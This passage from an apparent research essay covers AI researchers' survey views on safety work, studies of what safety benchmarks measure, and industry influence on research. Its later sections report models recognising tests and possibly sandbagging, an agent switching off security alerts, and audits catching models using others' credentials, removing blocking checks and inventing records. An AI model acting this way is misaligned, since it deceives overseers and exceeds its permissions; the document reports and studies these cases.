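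Sceptics can likewise attribute concern about AI risk to ignorance. Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. Field's finding is no better as evidence that worry comes from ignorance than the −0.23 figure is as evidence that scepticism comes from ignorance.

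### What researchers objected to in interviews

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, gave them the standard arguments that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and asked what they thought. Field later transcribed 42 of these interviews and used the language model Claude to extract the main objections. He turned the nine most common into statements for the survey, rewording some as claims in favour of safety. The table shows six of the nine. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

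| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average (1–5) | Academics' average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
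| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

Few people thought safety work was a waste of time. Many more thought the danger was distant, exaggerated or easy to stop. This supports the explanation that researchers neglected alignment because it didn't seem urgent, although 42% is a minority and the academics' average was close to neutral.

The replies also suggest that people readily agree with a general duty. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. A risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but a person who holds both views probably won't change research topic just because they think researchers should be concerned.

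Field reports that Gates found machine learning researchers preferred reading material written by and for people in their own field, with more technical content and less philosophy. Field's respondents similarly rated Russell's essay the most plausible of the four passages. These findings concern what researchers like to read, and Field's experiment shows that they can find an essay plausible without changing their views much.

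Researchers' taste for technical material may itself come from their training. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, traces academics' reluctance to speculate to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for promising more than it could deliver. It recounts that the community then became much more cautious and valued rigorous current results over predictions about the future. This norm had a good justification, since the field had overpromised, but it would discourage research on systems that didn't exist yet, even in a field without benchmarks.

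The norm should matter less as the systems arrive. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those in universities were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth in capabilities. People at the companies may know more about what is coming, or people who expect dramatic progress may be more likely to join them. Field, Douglas and Krueger chose the 25 for their prominence, so their answers can't be compared directly with those of Gates's interviewees.

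### Support for more safety research

The best-known figures on researchers' priorities come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In the 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues describe, 1,329 of the 2,778 participants answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to now. Of those, 70% said more or much more.

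The share of surveyed researchers who wanted more safety research was 49% in 2016 and 69% in 2022. AI Impacts ran the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 72% wanted more safety research. In a separate survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% did. Apart from the 2016 figure, the share has stayed at about seven in ten, though all these surveys predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

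The safety research that respondents supported was much broader than alignment. The question defined it as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities, and gave examples that included interpretability, formal verification, long-term existential risks and policy research on how the public could benefit from AI. Grace and colleagues added work on bias to the examples for some respondents, but this did not significantly change the answers. A respondent could answer "much more" because they wanted better rules on deepfakes or because they wanted to prevent an AI takeover.

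Researchers worry about different risks. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of risk that concerned them most over the next five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was in only 26.8% of the experts' top threes.

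Grace and colleagues also asked about alignment specifically. They summarised Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked how important and how hard this problem was, and how valuable it was to work on. Of the respondents, 54% said it was very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% said it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

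These answers are consistent with each other if researchers judge a project by its chance of success as well as its importance, as in the earlier credit calculation. They are some evidence against the claim that researchers want to work on alignment but incentives hold them back, because in that case more of them should have called it the better use of time. Incentives could still have shaped what researchers believe is valuable, since few people like to think they are working on the wrong problem.

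### Who answers the surveys

About 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum summary of the results, objected that researchers with little concern about AI might not have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise argued that the survey might be biased towards an alarmist view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both biases could be present, since people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to hope for great benefits and to fear great harm.

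Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard University gave a median probability of about 50% that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Slightly different wording and a gap of more than two years probably contributed to the difference, but the audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which most of those researchers had not done.

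The survey's result is fairly robust to this problem. If 70% of the 15% who took part want more safety research, they make up 10.5% of everyone contacted. A majority of everyone contacted would agree if at least 46.5% of non-respondents did, because 0.85 × 46.5% is 39.5%. Non-respondents would have to be far less supportive than respondents to overturn the majority, though a true figure of 55% or 60% is quite plausible. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This makes bias from characteristics such as where people work or studied less likely, but respondents and non-respondents within each group could still hold different opinions.

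The 2024 round had a lower response rate. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which it analysed 1,580 after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used to build its list. The survey is therefore most informative about researchers whose careers depend on conference papers, the same group that the criticism of benchmark culture is about.

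### Which problems specialists would fund

A general preference for more safety research doesn't show which problems should get it. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical AI reliability and security research. It invited 515 people, most of whom had written important papers in these areas, and 53 completed at least one assessment.

The specialists scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. An area counted as important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It counted as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a promise score, with a maximum of 25. These were the top five areas, with the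 number of raters in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
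| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have dropped to third. Oversight of agents has the most reliable position on the list because nine people rated it. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as a rough guide.

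Six of the ten areas the specialists ranked highest involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests are rare in papers at the main conferences, where interpretability is the largest safety topic. The specialists also valued interpretability, but they put parts of it among eight areas they considered highly important and unlikely to yield much for $10 million in two years.

Some of this mismatch may arise because the conference counts leave out company reports, and companies test their own models for weapons knowledge and hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues also asked what an additional $10 million would achieve, so an area that already has many researchers, such as interpretability, could score lower without being less valuable overall.

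All but one of the 53 specialists rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability. If they are right, a modest budget could pay for useful work, and difficulty can't be the whole reason these problems are neglected. However, the specialists mostly rated areas they had expertise in, so many were judging whether more money for their own subject would be well spent.

### Why agreement seldom turns into work

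In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of researchers said that society should give safety research more priority. That year, safety papers made up 1.5% of papers at the three main conferences. Conference incentives may be keeping other researchers from acting on their beliefs, but these figures alone don't show that.

Both figures could be true even if nothing kept researchers from working on safety. Suppose everyone in the 70% wanted the safety share to double from 1.5% to 3%. About one paper in 67 would have to change topic, so nearly all of the people who wanted the change could keep their current topics. Similarly, most people who sincerely think their country needs more nurses don't retrain as nurses. The gap would be stronger evidence of an obstacle if researchers had said that alignment was the most valuable thing they personally could work on.

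The survey question also let respondents agree without naming another kind of research that should get less, or giving up anything of their own. When Grace and colleagues asked how valuable it is to work on alignment compared with other problems, respondents were less enthusiastic. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a similar gap in private life, where some AI researchers say, when asked, that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but otherwise seem to live as they did before.

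The trend over time also suggests that general support has little to do with what researchers publish. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose from 69% to 72%, while the share of safety papers at the main conferences quadrupled. However, researchers were asked whether they wanted more than the current amount. If that amount had grown and the same proportion still wanted more, the amount they wanted must have risen too, at least among those who had noticed the growth.

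Asking researchers how they chose their latest project, and what they turned down for it, would test the incentive explanation more directly than the surveys by Field and by Grace and colleagues, which concentrated on what people believed. Sambasivan and colleagues came closer in their interviews about the low status of data work. But people aren't always reliable about their own motives, and it is more comfortable to blame reviewers than to admit finding a topic dull. A survey could get around this by asking researchers to choose between pairs of imaginary projects that differed at random in topic, chance of publication and length. If many switched to oversight once publication was equally likely, incentives would be the better explanation. If they kept choosing other topics, the 70% would look more like an expression of goodwill.

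## Studies of what safety benchmarks measure

In the earlier credit calculation, a good benchmark raised an oversight project's expected credit above its rival's. Because machine learning researchers pursue scores, some safety researchers want to draw the rest of the field into safety work by supplying benchmarks whose scores matter for safety. The plan works only if models that score higher on these benchmarks are actually safer, which several studies have tested since 2024.

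### The case for safety benchmarks

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* never mentions AGI and only hints at human extinction. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, explained why in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter. He wanted over a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, far more than the small community already worried about extinction could provide. He doubted that philosophical arguments about alignment would recruit them, and preferred to offer interesting problems and make safety work prestigious.

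Supporters of safety benchmarks argue that machine learning advances through metrics, because a shared score makes small improvements visible and lets people build on them. They conclude that work on a new problem should begin with a good metric, preferably an automatic one, since human judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent. They also say a good dataset can stay useful long after the methods of its time have fallen out of use. Some think even a flawed safety benchmark is better than none, because critics can identify its faults more easily than those of a vague promise.

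Hendrycks and colleagues suggested building benchmarks from unusual and extreme events, some of them simulated, to find out where systems fail. For example, a self-driving car should stop at a stop sign, but not at one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Any one such case is rare, but a mistake can kill someone.

The preference for automatic metrics is a problem for oversight research, because researchers who avoid using human judges will struggle to measure what people can check.

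### Comparing safety scores with capability scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable in general. Hendrycks was one of the researchers, so the criticism comes partly from a leading advocate of safety benchmarks.

They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark so that the average was 0 and the spread was the same. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then

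capability score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ Bᵢⱼ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks, which means a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest. On this measure, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and a Qwen model less than a hundredth of its size scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on safety with their order on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

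ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on safety. Two models differ by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. Identical orders would give 1 and opposite orders −1. Only five of the 120 possible safety orders would give 0.9 or more, so chance would rarely produce such a close match.

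The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, which is a rough guide to what counts as high. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models. Every test is scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
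| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
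| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked capability. Capability related differently to tests of what a model knows about ethics and tests of what it does. More capable models were better at recognising wrong acts in ETHICS, but more likely to flatter the user. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as a rule, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict which benchmarks would track capability.

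### When general progress passes for safety progress

If a company trains a larger model and its TruthfulQA score rises from 50% to 65%, the extra training could explain the whole improvement, even if nobody at the company did any safety research. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for announcing such an improvement as an advance in safety. They point out that Google DeepMind reported one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety metric, although BBQ's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

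Safetywashing can happen without any intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues observe that work from a well-known safety team tends to count as safety research by default, and that grants can encourage researchers to describe ordinary work as safety research. Some papers in the conference counts may have been classified as safety research for these reasons, since the classifiers relied on titles and abstracts.

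The choice of formula can also hide poor calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.098 because the formula also rewards accuracy. Their calibration errors are 0 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error.

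Defenders of the correlated benchmarks can reply that some safety properties improve with capability. A weak model told to "delete the old backups" might delete all of them, while a stronger one would understand the instruction. A test of this would track capability and still measure something that matters. Ren and colleagues accept that some properties improve this way, but argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that ordinary progress won't fix. On this view, a correlation helps to show where extra research is needed but doesn't establish whether the property matters.

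Improving a property also doesn't guarantee less harm. If a model's rate of serious errors falls from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 5,000, but people give it 20 times as many tasks, the number of serious errors quadruples.

Another possible explanation for the correlations is that the companies with the most computing power also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues' results for base models, which have not had chatbot training, make this less likely. Among base models, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, and MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.64.

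A correlation also depends on which methods developers have tried. In the five-model example, suppose a new training method makes the least capable model the safest. The safety ranks become 2, 3, 5, 4 and 1, the squared differences sum to 22, and ρ drops from 0.9 to −0.1, although the test is the same. A high correlation may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found a way to improve the property separately from capability. Dropping every benchmark with a high correlation could discourage people from looking for such a way. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

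Ren and colleagues' criticism of scalable oversight is weaker. They correlated models' own scores on GPQA and QuALITY with capability and concluded that much work on oversight repackages general progress. But GPQA's creators wanted hard questions for experiments on how people could get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A person who accepts every answer makes 70 correct judgements. If an oversight method helps that person accept 65 of the right answers and reject 24 of the 30 wrong ones, the total rises to 89. The 19 extra correct judgements measure the effect of oversight, which the model's own score leaves out because it measures only capability. Ren and colleagues have a stronger case against researchers who report the model's score alone.

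### Wider reviews of validity

A safety benchmark might mistakenly measure capability, or something else, instead of safety. "Construct validity" is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of validity, even counting papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

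Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a test of 200 questions, a lead of 82% to 80% is about half a standard error and could easily be luck, so a paper that reports it as a new best score may not have found a better model.

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks of all kinds, and only 8.1% were about alignment. They note that alignment benchmarks often target properties, such as harmlessness, that people define differently. The reviewers' judgements also varied, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 on a sample of papers that two experts read.

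Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two tests that measure the same property should rank models in a similar order. The capability benchmarks mostly did, but those for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often agreed weakly or not at all. In one analysis, a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

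Desai and colleagues also looked more closely at BBQ, which is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Ignoring signs, BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so it looks more like a measure of reasoning than of bias.

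As Desai and colleagues point out, weak agreement doesn't prove that either test is bad. One bias benchmark might test stereotypes and another hiring decisions, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Either way, a company that reports a single bias score tells the public little about the model's other biases.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass rate, which gives every failure the same weight, regardless of how likely it is to come up in use or how bad it would be. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. The table applies this to their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.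 The last column is recalculated from their formula because their published results for violence and sexual content don't match it.

| Type of request | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Expected answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

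Requests about violence have the lowest refusal rate, but the model would answer about six times as many sexual requests. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, and it doesn't account for how severe the harm is. A single answer that helps someone plan an attack could matter more than all 901. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

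Some developers of safety benchmarks don't use published ones themselves. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers, four of whom worked in industry. For decisions about real products, those in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. Developers often didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. Five interviews are too few to represent the industry, and the developers mostly worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, not loss of control. But the interviews suggest how researchers could get a publication from a benchmark that doesn't help anyone decide whether a model is safe.

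### Models that recognise a test

All these studies assume that models behave roughly the same in tests as elsewhere, but that assumption has become less reliable. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of its models is better at detecting tests. The clues include made-up data, inconsistent replies from software tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction.

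*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of what would happen if models behaved well only when they thought they were being graded. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

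In Hsu and Arnesen's study, a model's belief about the purpose of a test seemed to matter more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Suppose an agent tidying a computer finds a file warning it not to delete a folder. If it thinks the test is about respecting warnings, it will leave the folder alone. But it may think the test is about ignoring malicious instructions planted in files, and delete the folder to pass. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which they guessed the right purpose, and in 22.8% of those in which they guessed the opposite purpose.

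Harder cases might produce more wrong guesses, so this comparison alone can't show that the guess caused the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The study covers just six models, and its test cases only approximately match the real ones.

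*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. These results are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite seeming to conflict at first, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark is grading. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

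A test score can be too high or too low, and a correction that works for one model may not work for the next. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or on its own initiative. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal some of this underperformance, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

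Agents that can recognize a test create a new difficulty for the strategy of recruiting researchers through benchmarks. An image classifier couldn't tell that a picture of a stop sign was part of a test. A benchmark for today's agents may need frequent rebuilding to stay realistic, which would make it less useful as a fixed target that researchers can share for years.

### Changes to how researchers measure safety

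Researchers can limit safetywashing by holding capability constant. The simplest way is to train a copy of a model with the new safety method and compare it with the original. This takes little more work than an ordinary experiment. It doesn't help a company compare a new model with last year's, because many other things have changed too. The company could instead compare the new model's score with the score expected from its capability. Suppose earlier models gained five safety points for every point of capability, and last year's model scored 70, exactly on the trend. If the new model has two more points of capability and scores 82, the expected score is 80, so the trend leaves only two of the 12 extra points unexplained.

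Estimating how safety scores change with capability requires scores from many models, and the estimate is least reliable for a model more capable than any before it. Subtracting this trend could also hide a real improvement that came with capability, so researchers should publish the raw score too. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such adjustments. Early studies of image corruption used a measure that adjusted for capability, but later studies drifted away from it. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability, as calibration error does.

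Validity checks are meant to catch tests that measure the wrong thing altogether. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist that asks benchmark makers to define the property, justify the tasks and analyse the errors. Desai and colleagues' comparison needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, but they have released the data, so someone with a new benchmark can make a comparison with fairly little computation by running some of the same models on it. The larger burden may fall on the benchmark's makers, who could learn after months of work that their test of honesty is mainly a test of general knowledge. That finding would be useful to everybody else but would make their paper harder to publish.

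Hidden tests address a different fault, which is that public questions can end up in a model's training data and researchers can gradually tune their methods to them. Bean and colleagues cite a case in which models did markedly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Keeping some questions secret makes this kind of leak easier to detect. But somebody has to guard them, run the tests and replace any questions that leak, and outsiders can't look for flaws like the one in the question about Maria and John. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising that a question is a test.

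Oversight research needs studies with people, because an automatic score can't show whether a person using a given method catches a model's mistakes. To test whether a new method raises the share of correct human judgements from 60% to 70%, researchers need about 350 independent judgements with the method and 350 without it, by the usual statistical standards. At 20 minutes each, these judgements take more than 230 hours, not counting recruitment or training. The time required may help explain why so few safety papers include such studies.

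Experts may also disagree about the right answer. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed had asked clinicians to label harmful replies about mental health, and needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get acceptable agreement. Another thought some disagreement of this kind was worth keeping, since people hold different views of what is safe. Researchers who report only the majority's answer lose that information, but a benchmark with several acceptable answers makes it harder to tell which model performed best.

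Safety tests can be unrealistic, and models can recognise them as tests. Evidence from deployment addresses both problems, and it can also reveal failures that few benchmark designers would have thought to test for. Infobae describes one such case, in which a user told an agent at OpenAI not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover automatic monitoring notices and switched off security alerts.

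Such evidence often arrives only after something has gone wrong, and rare failures require a lot of it. If a company checks 10,000 tasks and finds no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that would be about 300 serious failures a day. The checks also have to catch the failures that occur while protecting users' privacy.

OpenAI combines deployment monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which other AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that these audits caught models using credentials that weren't theirs, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* explains that an audit's results don't show how often a problem occurs in real use, and that they depend on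 the auditors' access and resources. An audit may therefore find nothing because it was too small.

Companies control most of the logs and internal models needed to study AI systems in deployment. A doctoral student can download TruthfulQA in minutes but usually can't get a company's records of what its agents did. If reviewers gave more credit for evidence from deployment and outsiders didn't get better access, company researchers would benefit most, and many academics would still have only public benchmarks.

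## How employers and funders affect the choice of problems

Researchers at AI companies can often see logs and unreleased models that academics can't, but they also answer to employers, who reward different things than the research community does. Conference reviewers give credit for results that everyone can read, whereas an employer may value a result more if competitors can't read it. A researcher who makes a chatbot cheaper to run may earn a promotion without publishing anything, but one who publishes a much-cited paper on the chatbot's flaws may annoy the colleagues who sell it, even though the paper improves the researcher's standing in the field. Funders may care mainly about whether a project fits the purpose of their grant.

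Criticism of benchmark culture focuses on the credit researchers get from their peers. If money from employers and funders has more influence on what they work on, changing how conferences judge papers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### How money reaches a research topic

Companies affect which topics researchers work on through the jobs they create and the people they promote. High pay doesn't in itself favour one topic over another. In 2024, new American doctorate holders going into industry expected higher median salaries than those going into academic jobs, in every broad field. But if a company pays its safety and capabilities researchers alike, it draws people out of universities without necessarily changing the share of them who work on safety.

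Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (*Science*, 2023) that only 21% of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities went to industry in 2004, compared with almost 70% in 2020. According to Stanford HAI, the share reached 77% in 2022 and then fell to 65% in 2024. Companies hired nearly the same number in both years (280 and 288), while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. The Computing Research Association's annual survey, which covers all new computing doctorates in the United States, shows almost no change in industry's share, from 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025. Most new graduates still go to industry, but the share has stopped growing, at least for now.

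Which researchers move to industry may matter as much as how many do. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move, and that their later work tends to be less novel and have less impact. Companies may be giving them narrower problems, or the researchers may be doing their most original work in secret, which a study of publications would miss.

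Computing power and access to models affect the choice of topic more directly, because they determine which experiments a researcher can run. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's image-recognition models in 2021 were on average 29 times as large as academic ones. On Canada's shared research computers, demand for graphics processors had grown 25-fold since 2013, and supply had recently met only a fifth of it. The United Nations University reports that companies produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing details such as dataset size for some of their most resource-intensive systems. An academic can still study a smaller open model, but testing the safeguards around a company's unreleased model requires the company's cooperation.

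Employers also decide what their staff may publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found signs of a general fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, and they cite a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind was holding research back to keep its competitive edge. Researchers whose best work stays secret have less to show their next employer, which gives them a reason to prefer topics they can publish on. Safety can be one of these topics, because a safety paper may reassure customers and regulators while revealing little that helps rivals. Secrecy could therefore lead some ambitious researchers to work on safety.

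Companies appear to influence research more by employing people than by funding outsiders. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 0.6% of AI research had industry funding in 1998 and 9% in 2022, with public and non-profit bodies still the main funders. In 2020, 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had at least one industry co-author, though the two samples differ. Philanthropic grants can't directly explain most of the growth in safety research, judging by the acknowledgements in the safety papers counted earlier.

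### What companies and universities publish on safety

Strauss and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They collected papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, from January 2020 to March 2025. They counted a paper as safety and reliability research if it identified or reduced harms from AI, or made models safer or more reliable, before or after release. This definition is much broader than alignment and includes bias, privacy and policy. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

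On this measure, safety made up 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers (17%) and 438 of the universities' 3,578 (12%). These totals include the safety papers, which one table in the study leaves out of the 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers it lists as "all generative AI". Dividing by the table's figures would give 20% and 14% instead. If each paper is counted whole rather than in fractions, the shares are 15% and 12%.

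The universities published more safety papers in total, but the companies gave safety a larger share of their output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. These figures don't fit a simple story in which profit makes companies neglect safety and universities make up for it. However, most of the companies' papers came from Google, which supplied 969 of the 1,527.

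The companies concentrated on alignment training and on testing models. They published little on ethics and bias, which Strauss and colleagues say is now almost entirely an academic concern. To look for other gaps, the team searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects. The table gives some results, with rates calculated from the team's counts.

| Subject | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
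|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Audits, disclosure and standards | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and reward hacking | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |

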